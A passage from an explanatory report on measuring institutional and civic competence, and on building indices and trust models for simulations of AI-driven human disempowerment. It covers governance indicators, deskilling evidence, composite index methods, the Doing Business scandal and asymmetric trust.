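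EleutherAI's best proposal for improving the estimates is to apply new audits to old models. Suppose an audit in 2026 flags 2.5 per cent of a model's tasks, and later audits of the same model flag 4, then 4.8, then 4.9 per cent. The true rate is probably about 5 per cent, so coverage in 2026 was about half. In Anthropic's reports, the same models score worse on newer audits. This fits the prediction that audits improve, but the AI models that judge the results also changed between reports, and stricter judging could have the same effect. The method works only once the flagged rate levels off, and only if somebody has kept the old model and a representative sample of its work. The agency would also need to keep each claim's file as the AI and the reviewer saw it, along with the version of the AI that decided it.

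## Finding proxies for institutional and civic competence

The invented benefits agency can test its reviewers because it has only twenty of them and keeps its old claims. Nobody can test a whole government or electorate this way, so a modeller working on that scale needs a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of one that cannot be observed directly. Before accepting a proxy for competence, the modeller should check three things:

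1. **Causal link:** the modeller can say how a change in competence would change the proxy.
2. **Movement:** the proxy changes by more than its margin of error over the period the model steps through, usually a year.
3. **Survival:** the link still holds once AI does much of the work.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators score more than 200 economies on six aspects of government. Government effectiveness is the closest of the six to institutional competence. It covers perceptions of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of the government's decisions. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method, which combines 35 existing sources, including surveys of households and firms and ratings by experts, into annual scores that now run to 2024.

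A statistical model treats each source as a noisy measure of a country's effectiveness, which nobody can observe directly. The standard error of a country's score is 1/√(1 + Σ1/σ²), where σ is the typical error of each source and the sum runs over the sources that cover the country. Suppose eight sources each have a σ of 0.6, on a scale where the standard deviation between countries is 1. The standard error is then 0.21, and the 90 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 0.34. If the country's effectiveness fell by 0.03 a year, it would take about 23 years for its first and latest intervals to stop overlapping.

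Those figures are invented, but the real indicators change about as slowly. On point estimates alone, 65 per cent of economies improved in government effectiveness between 2004 and 2024. Jiang and colleagues count a change as significant only if the intervals for the two years don't overlap. By that test, about 7 per cent of economies improved on a typical indicator, and only 0.5 per cent declined in government effectiveness. The test is strict, since a difference can be significant even when two intervals overlap slightly. But a proxy that rarely shows a clear change in twenty years is of little use in a model with yearly steps. Some sources publish only every few years, and the Bank repeats their last value in between, which can smooth out yearly changes.

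Until 2025, the method fixed the world average at zero every year. This flaw would have mattered even more for a study of disempowerment, because if AI had weakened every government equally, no score would have changed. The revised model lets the average move. It also adds fixed reference points by reporting scores from 0 to 100, where 0 and 100 belong to hypothetical countries with the worst and best possible rating from every globally representative source.

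### V-Dem's experts

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions. Most concern democracy, but some concern how well the state works. O'Reilly and Murphy (2022) built the index in *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018* entirely from V-Dem data, so agreement between the two would not independently confirm either.

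The V-Dem project updates its data every year, now for 182 countries, and aims for at least five experts per question (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). Its main difficulty is that experts use the same words differently. Two experts might agree that a civil service stands at 1.2 on an underlying scale of impartiality, but if one calls anything above 1.0 "mostly" impartial and the other only anything above 1.5, they will give different answers. V-Dem's model estimates each expert's cut-off points and reliability from patterns of agreement. To compare experts on different countries, the project asks some of them to rate a second country, and many also rate short descriptions of imaginary countries.

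Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that the experts who supply V–Dem's yearly ratings judge stretches of time as a whole. The rating software lets them drag one answer across many years, so ten identical yearly ratings may be closer to one judgment than to ten. Such data should capture a coup better than a slow loss of skill in the civil service.

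### Administration and state capacity

The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration* (2024) is closer to what a modeller of institutions needs. It focuses on how national administrations work and leaves out policy outcomes such as life expectancy. It covers 120 countries, using 82 metrics from 17 sources, including V-Dem.

The index is poorly suited to tracking change over time, because its inputs date from anywhere between 2016 and 2023. Each metric runs from 0 for the worst country observed to 1 for the best, so a country's score can fall because the top country improved. Two of the sixteen equally weighted themes, digital services and workplace technology, rest entirely on a World Bank survey of digital government that governments fill in about themselves. A country that automated its offices could therefore raise its score on an eighth of the index while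 its staff grew less able.

Academic measures of state capacity are more carefully defined. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define capacity as the ability to carry out a state's core functions, such as collecting revenue, keeping order and administering policy. They estimate it from 21 indicators for each year from 1960 to 2015. Other researchers infer capacity from results. Brambor, in *The Lay of the Land*, gives the example of using vaccination rates to measure administrative ability. Hanson and Sigman object that a state without the result may have chosen not to act rather than been unable to. AI creates the opposite problem, because a state can achieve the result even though its officials could no longer produce it themselves.

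Their measure would be a good candidate if it were current, but the version that Our World in Data (2026) carried in July ended in 2015, before any government could have handed much work to today's AI systems. A modeller can use it to help set a starting value, but not to estimate AI's effect.

### Do the ratings measure competence?

Thomas (2010), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, argued that nobody had shown that the indicators measure the concepts they are named after. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced the indicators at the time, replied that her standard of validity was of little use for judging such indicators and that she had offered no evidence of actual errors. Their reply may satisfy someone who wants a rough ranking of countries, but it is less helpful to a modeller, who must know what the variable represents in order to specify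 what affects it and what it affects.

In *Growth and Governance*, Kurtz and Schrank (2007) argued that people rate a government as effective when the economy has been growing, regardless of how capable its officials are. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi answered that the evidence for this halo effect was weak and depended on how Kurtz and Schrank had set up the comparison. Jiang and colleagues now accept in general terms that expectations and recent events can influence perceptions. They also show that dropping any one source barely changes the scores, with correlations of at least 0.96. This suggests that a single bad source would do little harm, but the test would not detect a bias that all the sources share. If AI caused an economic boom, a halo effect could raise the ratings of governments whose own competence was falling.

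A similar dispute concerns V-Dem's expert ratings of democracy. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at indicators that need no expert judgment, such as how incumbents perform in elections. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings did show one. They suggested that the experts might have become biased, or that leaders were undermining democracy in ways these indicators miss.

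Members of the V-Dem team replied that whether democracy has declined depends heavily on how one defines and measures it. Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, searched 19 waves of surveys about US democracy for signs of the suspected bias and found none, though they concede this was not a direct test. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng say they wanted to provoke a debate rather than settle the trend.

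Biases that experts share could distort attempts to track disempowerment with their ratings. V-Dem's model allows for some experts being stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's cut-offs stay the same over time. If all the experts became stricter in the same years, perhaps after reading alarming news about AI, the model would record a decline even if the countries they rate had not changed. Asking the same experts to rate the same imaginary countries every few years would show whether their standards had changed, but not whether they had all misjudged a real country.

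### Civic competence

Civic competence is the knowledge, skills and dispositions that let citizens take part in and judge public decisions. For *The Civic Culture*, Almond and Verba (1963) interviewed about 5,000 people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Mexico. They asked whether people thought they could do anything about an unjust law, and about three-quarters of Americans said yes, compared with just over a quarter of Italians. The answers measure people's confidence in their own influence, which may be misplaced. Somebody with an AI system to draft complaints might say yes more readily, even if officials ignored every complaint.

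*Measuring Civic Competence in Europe* (Hoskins et al., 2008) presents a composite indicator built for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The indicator combines knowledge of democratic institutions with attitudes towards citizenship, social justice and participation. It uses data from a 1999 international study of 14-year-olds, so the data were nine years old when the indicator was published.

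The successor to that study is the International Civic and Citizenship Education Study, which tested pupils in their eighth year of school in 2009, 2016 and 2022. The latest round covered 22 countries and two German states. Pupils sit the test under supervision, so it should keep measuring what they know without AI. But it is hard to say why average scores fell in a number of countries between 2016 and 2022, because the pandemic closed schools between those two rounds.

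A test of 14-year-olds measures the inflow to a country's civic competence rather than the stock. Each year's school leavers are about a sixtieth of the adult population. If they knew 10 per cent less than the adults they replaced, the average adult's knowledge would fall by less than 0.2 per cent a year. A modeller who used the pupils' scores for the whole electorate would greatly overstate how fast knowledge was falling. The test would also miss any loss among adults who had stopped following politics because an AI system summarised it for them.

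### When AI does the work

Before the agency bought its AI system, its staff made the decisions, so the accuracy of those decisions was a good proxy for staff competence. This example covers only the agency's routine claims, which are easier than the mixed set in its competence test. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Before AI | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions correct as issued | 90% | 96% |
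| Decisions correct when staff work without AI | 90% | 75% |
| Competence index based on decisions issued | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Competence index based on unaided work | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Claimants are better off, since the agency now makes 40 mistakes per thousand claims, down from 100. The 96 per cent is also a fair measure of the agency's competence with AI. But if a modeller uses it to measure the staff's ability to catch the AI's mistakes or take over from it, the first index is 28 per cent too high and rises while that ability falls.

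In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) calls the first stage of this process capability masking, in which managers see good output and conclude that AI has replaced the underlying ability. Capability erosion follows when they act on that belief by hiring and training fewer people. The paper synthesizes existing studies and has no new data, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how fast it works.

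Governance ratings can fail in the same way. Ratings of government effectiveness include perceptions of public services, and a household that gets the right payment on time has no reason to know whether any official could have calculated it.

AI may also help produce the ratings. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, has outlined a pilot in which a language model prepares background information and provisional ratings for V-Dem, with sources that the experts can check. This could make the ratings easier to verify. But V-Dem's experts currently work independently, and five people who start from the same briefing may share its mistakes. If five equally reliable experts make independent errors, the standard error of their average is 45 per cent of a single expert's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 77 per cent. A statistical model that still treated the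 errors as independent would give too narrow a margin of error.

### Testing people without AI

The agency can track how well its staff work without AI by repeating its test on old claims. This testing is worth doing where a disempowerment model assumes people can check the AI, cover for it in an outage or take decisions back. It isn't worth doing for every skill; few offices need people who can do long division, for example, because calculators are reliable and easy to replace.

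The best-known precedent is the manual flying practice required of airline pilots, which under US rules includes departures and arrivals on instruments. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had mostly held up, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The sample is small, but the result is a warning to the agency, because its reviewers' work is entirely mental. It also shows that a test has to cover the right skill, since a pilot can control the aircraft well by hand and still lose track of its position.

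Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Figures for AI-assisted procedures alone could not have revealed this drop. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so a change in who was examined without AI could explain some of it.

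The test has to be large enough to meet the condition about movement. The agency's unaided accuracy falls by about 5 percentage points a year. If each of its 20 reviewers decides 10 test claims a year, the margin of error on the yearly change is more than 6 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a typical year's decline from chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the agency needs about 700 test claims a year, or 35 per reviewer. At 24 minutes each, these take 280 hours, about 1 per cent of the reviewers' working time.

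The agency should keep the results away from decisions about pay and dismissal. Otherwise reviewers have a reason to practise for the test, and their scores will be higher than they could manage if the AI failed on an ordinary day.

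## Combining indicators into one index

When a benefits office's AI system fails, staff can take over only if they have the skills, can open the claim files and are legally allowed to decide claims. A ministry that wants to measure all three with a single figure needs a composite index, which scales, weights and combines several indicators.

Suppose a ministry scores its offices from 0 to 1 on three indicators. (The offices and all their figures are invented.)

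- **Skill:** the share of claims that staff can decide correctly without AI.
- **Records:** the share of claim files that staff can open without AI.
- **Authority:** the share of claims that the law lets staff decide themselves.

The north office scores 0.9 for skill, 0.9 for records and 0.1 for authority. The south office scores 0.6 on all three. Either office can rank higher, depending on how the ministry builds the index.

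The usual guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the result. It acknowledges that building an index depends more on craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules, and it leaves open whether indicators should be combined at all.

### Choosing and scaling the indicators

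The handbook starts with a definition, because the definition determines which indicators belong. Mixing inputs with outputs is a common mistake. An innovation index that adds research spending to new products raises the score of a country that spends a lot and invents little. For the same reason, the ministry shouldn't add an office's training budget to that office's skill score.

Some data will be missing. If an office doesn't report its skill results, the ministry can drop the office, fill the gap with the average of the others, or try several plausible values. Using the average assumes that the office is typical, but it may have withheld its results because they were bad. The OECD handbook warns that no statistical test can detect whether data are missing for this kind of reason, and that a single filled-in value understates the uncertainty. The ministry could at least calculate the office's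 score twice, with the lowest and highest values that anyone would defend.

Indicators in different units also need a common scale. A popular method sets the worst office to 0 and the best to 1. Suppose that in another region skill runs from 0.7 to 0.8, while authority runs from 0.1 to 0.9. After rescaling, a difference of 0.1 in skill counts as much as a difference of 0.8 in authority. Another method, standardising, gives every indicator an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the ministry repeats this every year, the scores won't show a decline that affects all offices equally. The Worldwide Governance Indicators had this problem until 2025. The ministry avoids both problems because its three indicators are already shares of claims and need no rescaling.

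Anthropic's R&D Automation Index also avoids rescaling, because despite its name it reports the share of work that Claude leads. Reporting an average automation level instead would have required Anthropic to assume that the step from AL3 to AL4 is as big as the step from AL0 to AL1.

### Indicators with a common cause and indicators that make up the whole

Model builders often check whether indicators correlate before combining them, which makes sense if the indicators share a cause. Suppose a ministry tests staff by having them decide old claims, find planted errors and explain rules to claimants. If all three results depend on the same underlying skill, people who do well on one test should do well on the others, and a test that doesn't correlate with the others probably measures something else. Indicators that share a cause are called reflective or effect indicators. Averaging them reduces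 error, as averaging independent experts' estimates does.

Skill, records and authority are formative indicators because together they make up an office's capacity to take over. A new law can remove the staff's authority without changing their skill, so the two need not correlate. Dropping either one from the index changes what it measures.

The most common correlation check is Cronbach's alpha. For standardised indicators it equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of indicators and r is their average correlation. Suppose skill and records have a correlation of 0.8 across the ministry's offices, and authority is unrelated to either. The average correlation is then 0.27 and alpha 0.52, which most researchers would consider too low. Removing authority raises alpha to 0.89. A researcher who followed the check would therefore drop authority, even though it is the only indicator that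 shows the north office is in trouble.

A high correlation between indicators doesn't prove that they are reflective, since well-run offices may have both skilled staff and tidy records. The modeller has to decide whether they are reflective from how the system works. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) argues that even the split between reflective and formative indicators is too simple, and separates out covariates, which influence a variable without measuring it. Training hours would be a covariate of skill. Formative indicators remain controversial among measurement specialists, most of whom assume that indicators depend on the thing they measure. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call their own defence of them, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, a minority report. A modeller can avoid that dispute by calculating capacity from its parts without claiming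 that a hidden variable lies behind them.

### When one missing part is enough

The ministry now has to choose a rule for combining the three scores.

| Rule | North office (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | South office (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With the arithmetic mean, a high score makes up for a low one at a constant rate. With the geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, a low score gets harder to make up for as it approaches zero. With the minimum, high scores can't make up for a low one at all.

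Staff need the skill, the file and the authority to take over a claim, so the scarcest of the three limits how many claims they can take over. The same was true of the decisions that the benefits agency's staff could take back. The north office can take over at most 10 per cent of claims and the south office at most 60 per cent. The minimum therefore fits this function best, and it has a clear meaning as the upper limit on that share. The geometric mean ranks the offices correctly, but its value of 0.43 can't be read as a share of claims.

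An office may not reach its limit, because staff may be unable to open the files for some of the claims they have authority to decide. If the three conditions are independent, the south office can handle 22 per cent of claims without the AI (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the north office 8 per cent. Switching the AI off for a day would measure these shares directly, without any rule for combining scores.

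Averages suit parts that can replace each other. If claimants can apply by phone, by post or online, spare capacity in one channel can make up for a shortage in another, so the ministry could add the three capacities together.

Measurement error biases the minimum downward, because the lowest score tends to be one the ministry has underestimated. If each of the south office's three scores has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest will average about 0.56, even though all the true values are 0.60.

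The handbook also recommends testing whether a ranking holds under other reasonable choices. With the arithmetic mean, the north office loses its lead once authority gets more than 37.5 per cent of the weight. If the ministry drew that weight at random between 20 and 50 per cent, the north office would lead in 58 per cent of the runs. That figure is the share of tested weights that put the north office ahead, not the probability that it is better prepared. Every run uses an average, which is the wrong rule for this function, so testing more weights wouldn't help.

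### Weights are not importance

Equal weights don't give indicators equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who rates staff by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration. They measure each indicator's influence by its squared correlation with the overall rating. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, the result is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. (Paruolo and colleagues give 0.016 for the others, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

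Suppose the dean then standardises the scores so that all three have the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to both, the squared correlations with the overall score are 0.66 for teaching, 0.66 for administration and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts for almost three times as much as publishing, even though the formula gives them the same weight.

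Paruolo and colleagues checked six indices, including two popular university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the indicators' influence on the overall score. In most cases, other weights couldn't have fixed this because of how the indicators correlated.

Their measure is useful for rankings, but it only captures differences between the ranked units. If the law restricted every office to 10 per cent of claims, authority would not affect which office came first, but the limit would still prevent all of them from taking over the other 90 per cent. A modeller who dropped authority because it did not affect the ranking would remove the main constraint on the system.

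The weights in an average set how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another. With equal weights, 0.1 more skill makes up for 0.1 less authority, which few people at the ministry would accept if asked directly.

### The price of a year of life

Since 1990, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the UNDP switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a gain in one component would no longer fully make up for a loss in another. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country.

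Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, it was 51 cents per person per year. In the richest countries it was about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times Zimbabwe's. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have increased the country's score.

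This follows from the formula. Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life expectancy raises a country's index by about H / (3(L − 20)), where H is its index, L is its life expectancy and 20 is the minimum on the scale. Zimbabwe had an index of 0.14 and a life expectancy of 47, so an extra year added only 0.0017. A country with the same life expectancy and an index of 0.56 would have gained four times as much. Zimbabwe's index was so low because its income was barely above the scale's minimum, which meant that longer lives added little to the index while extra income added a great deal.

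In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index*, Ravallion calculated that the country could have reached the next-lowest score, that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with either a life expectancy of 154 years or an income of $240 a year per person.

Ravallion acknowledged that Zimbabwe was an extreme case. The UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean and give Benin as their example, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806. On those figures, an extra year of life is worth about $340 of annual income. With the arithmetic mean and the same scales, it would be worth about $390, so the choice of mean matters much less when no component is near the bottom of its scale. A disempowerment model is likely to resemble Zimbabwe's case more than Benin's, because it tracks quantities that may fall towards zero.

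Francisco Rodriguez defended the Human Development Index and said that its trade-offs were irrelevant. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez had also criticised the old version of the index for assuming constant trade-offs, which is hard to reconcile with calling trade-offs irrelevant. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Ravallion's alternative had more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produced less sensible rankings.

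GDP combines very different things, but it uses market prices as weights and has a long-established body of theory behind it. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, uses "mashup" for an index that lacks such guidance, which leaves its builder free to choose the parts and the weights. He doubts that mashups add much to a dashboard that shows each part separately. An index of human leverage would be a mashup by his definition, since no market sets a rate of exchange between legal authority and skill.

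### How Doing Business ended

People who build an index can also be pressured over how they combine its indicators. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there, using a simple average of their scores on ten topics. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell from 78th to 85th, even though its score had improved, because the countries around it had improved more. Chinese officials had already complained about the ranking while the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital.

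Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank to investigate, report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that aides to the Bank's president then asked how the ranking would look with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. They write that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, told staff that including the data was impossible for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

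Finally, a few managers of the index looked for individual data points where they could justify a different value. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. These judgment calls raised China's score by nearly one point. Countries in that part of the table had such similar scores that this moved China up seven places, back to 78th.

Machen and colleagues reported that Georgieva had been directly involved in efforts to improve China's ranking. Georgieva, who was head of the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, disagreed "fundamentally" with their account of her role (IMF, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the Fund's board later concluded its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business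 in September 2021, after finding irregularities in the 2020 edition too.

Its successor, Business Ready, has three main categories: regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice. Lawder reported for Reuters that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore took the top spots in these categories when it launched. People can still alter the data behind separate scores, but a change to one category's data doesn't affect the other scores.

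The ministry would face similar pressure if an office's budget depended on its rank. It should publish the formula, and also keep the original scores and a public record of every later change and the reason for it. The formula alone wouldn't be enough, because anyone who recalculated China's rank from the altered data would also have got 78th.

### An index inside a simulation

A bad index puts some offices in the wrong order in a ranking, but in a simulation it also helps determine what happens next. The usual methods were designed for comparing countries, and the OECD handbook lists the time dimension among the subjects that need more attention in later editions.

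Suppose a modeller represents the north office's capacity to take over as one stock, starting at the arithmetic mean of 0.63. Training raises skill from 0.9 to 1.0, and the index rises to 0.67. A new law that raised authority from 0.1 to 0.2 would produce the same index. But after the training, staff can still take over at most 10 per cent of claims, while the law would raise that limit to 20 per cent. The simulation represents both changes identically, so it will give one of them the wrong effect.

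The parts also change at different speeds. Parliament can restore authority in a day, but rebuilding the staff's skill may take years. If a model combined them into a single stock with one recovery rate, authority would recover too slowly, skill too quickly, or both.

One part can also affect another. Staff who aren't allowed to decide claims get no practice, so the lack of authority gradually reduces their skill. If skill falls by 2 per cent a month, it drops from 0.9 to 0.43 in three years. If Parliament then raises authority to 0.9, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.74, but the staff can take over at most 43 per cent of claims. A model with separate stocks would show that the delay had caused lasting damage, and that the office needs training as well as the new law.

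A modeller should therefore keep the parts as separate stocks if any of these is true:

- Different things fill or drain them.
- They change or recover at very different speeds.
- A change in one part affects another.
- The system needs all of them to work.

Skill and authority meet all four conditions. If the three skill tests reflect the same skill, their results meet none of the conditions, so the modeller can average them into one stock.

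The ministry can still have its single figure. At each step, the model can calculate the limit on claims from the separate values for skill, records and authority, and report it to the ministry alongside those values. Other parts of the simulation should use this figure as an input only if they depend on the limit itself, as the number of claims left waiting during an outage does.

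## Modelling trust that is lost faster than it is gained

Public trust in the benefits agency is a single stock that may drain faster than it fills, and a modeller can represent this in one equation. The evidence for a difference between the two rates comes mostly from questionnaires about imaginary news, and it supports a smaller difference than the familiar saying about trust suggests.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

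Trustworthiness is how well the agency treats claimants. Trust is what claimants believe about that treatment, and reliance is what they do, such as accepting a decision without appealing. Published definitions of trust differ on whether it is a belief or an action. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) defines it as a belief that an institution will "act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour". *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible, which is closer to reliance.

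Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can change separately. If the AI makes more errors and nobody notices, its trustworthiness falls while trust stays the same. Claimants have only one agency to apply to, so they may keep relying on it after they stop trusting it.

Trust has to be a stock in the agency's model because people remember how an office treated them. The model can calculate trustworthiness from the accuracy of decisions, and reliance from trust and other factors, such as how hard it is to appeal. Trust affects the rest of the system only through what people do, so the modeller could leave it out if it didn't change anyone's behaviour.

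Keeping trustworthiness separate from trust also shows whether a fall in trust is a problem. *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework* (Bearth and Siegrist, 2021) questions the habit of treating low public trust as a deficit. If the agency's decisions get worse, claimants who trust it less and appeal more help to correct them.

### One equation, two time constants

Suppose the agency asks a sample of claimants how many decisions in a hundred they expect it to get right, and how many they think it got right recently. (All the agency's figures are invented.) The average answers, written as shares, are trust and perceived performance. Both have the same unit, so the model can subtract one from the other:

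change in trust per year = (perceived performance − trust) / time constant

Trust moves towards perceived performance and, like the water in Forrester's glass, slows as the gap shrinks. After one time constant, about 63 per cent of the original gap has closed. To make trust easier to lose than to gain, the modeller uses a short time constant when perceived performance is below trust and a long one when it is above.

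Suppose trust and perceived performance both start at 0.7. Newspapers then report a faulty eligibility rule, and perceived performance drops to 0.3 for two years before it returns to 0.7. The time constant for losses is two years.

| Years since the drop | Trust, if gains take 8 years | Trust, if gains take 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
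| 15 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With the slow gains, trust takes about 13 years after the bad spell ends to return to within 0.05 of its old level. If gains were as fast as losses, it would take about 3 years.

When performance fluctuates, the equation makes trust settle below average performance. Suppose perceived performance switches between 0.7 and 0.3 every month, averaging 0.5. Trust settles near 0.38, where gains and losses balance. In good months it rises at a rate of (0.7 − 0.38)/8, or 0.04 a year, and in bad months it falls at (0.38 − 0.3)/2, also 0.04 a year. Four months in five would have to be good to hold trust at 0.5.

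The agency would therefore lose more trust with an erratic AI system than with a steady one that has the same average performance. A modeller can also cause this loss by accident, because adding random noise to perceived performance to make the output look realistic lowers simulated trust even though nothing at the agency has changed.

### Slovic's 45 news items

The standard evidence that trust is lost faster than it is gained comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Respondents read 45 hypothetical news items about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

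*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis in which bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a scale from −7 to +7, while good news raised it by an average of 3.07.

That is a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The ratings measure the size of a single change, not its speed, but a modeller who applied the ratio to time constants anyway would pair a loss constant of 2 years with a gain constant of about 3 years. Trust in the worked example would then recover in 5 years instead of 13, and monthly alternation would leave it at 0.46 instead of 0.38. Even when used this way, Slovic's averages don't justify the ratio of 4 to 1 in the table above.

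### Is the asymmetry in trust or in the news?

Bad news may reveal more about an agency than good news does. Suppose claimants expect the agency to get 0.7 of its decisions right. News that it keeps tidy records might suggest a figure of 0.8, while news that it falsified them might suggest 0.1. The gap from the expected figure is 0.1 for the good news and 0.6 for the bad, so the bad news moves trust six times as far, even if the model uses the same time constant for both.

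Slovic's list gives some reason for this suspicion. Falsified records and drunken employees were among the items that lowered trust most, while one of the milder pieces of good news was that the managers gave money to local charities. The item that raised trust most was a local board's authority to close the plant, which gives people leverage and isn't really news about performance.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, sorted Slovic's items into specific events, such as an accident, and general policies, such as careful staff training. They then ran a new study with items written for the purpose and a scale from −3 to +3. Eiser and White give the averages for the nuclear industry:

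| Items | Gain from good news | Loss from bad news | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| New events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| New policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

Bad events lower trust much more than good events raise it, but there is no such asymmetry for the new policies. When White and Eiser attributed the items to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably, good policies affected trust more than bad ones did.

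How people respond to news also depends on what they already believe. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys in which people who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after good news as well as bad. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also found bad news more informative than good. Eiser surveyed attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Their opinions had shifted only modestly against nuclear power, and their earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

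Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the two explanations against each other by studying how 396 people in Britain responded to news about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect overall, but people with clear views for or against mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news also had more effect than good news on people in the middle, who had no strong prior view for it to confirm. This is the best evidence here that trust itself is asymmetric, although the bad news may have been more strongly negative than the good news was positive.

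If prior belief drives most of the effect, a single pair of time constants is the wrong structure. Claimants who trust the agency would lose trust slowly and regain it quickly, while those who distrust it would do the opposite. The modeller would need separate stocks for the two groups, and average trust would depend on how many people each group contained.

Perceived performance may also be too narrow an input. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) ran two experiments in which managers either detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly gave the all-clear, and were either open or secretive about it. Caution and openness affected trust more than being right did. In a nuclear version that Eiser and White describe, trust rose by 0.22 points on average when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they weren't. An open false alarm raised trust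 more than an open, correct warning, and a concealed miss reduced trust by far the most. This evidence suggests that if the agency announced it was rechecking 400 claims and then found nothing wrong, the false alarm might increase trust, whereas an equation based only on accuracy would predict a loss.

These studies can't supply a time constant. Participants reacted once to each imaginary event, and Eiser and White acknowledge that they hadn't tested the effect of several events in a row. Siegrist (2021) reviews the wider field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concludes that most studies use surveys, which provide limited information about causes, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked.

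### Trust in a robot search team

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, measured trust over time, though only over minutes. They had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. Participants chose how far apart the robots spread and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused for a report if 45 seconds went by without one.

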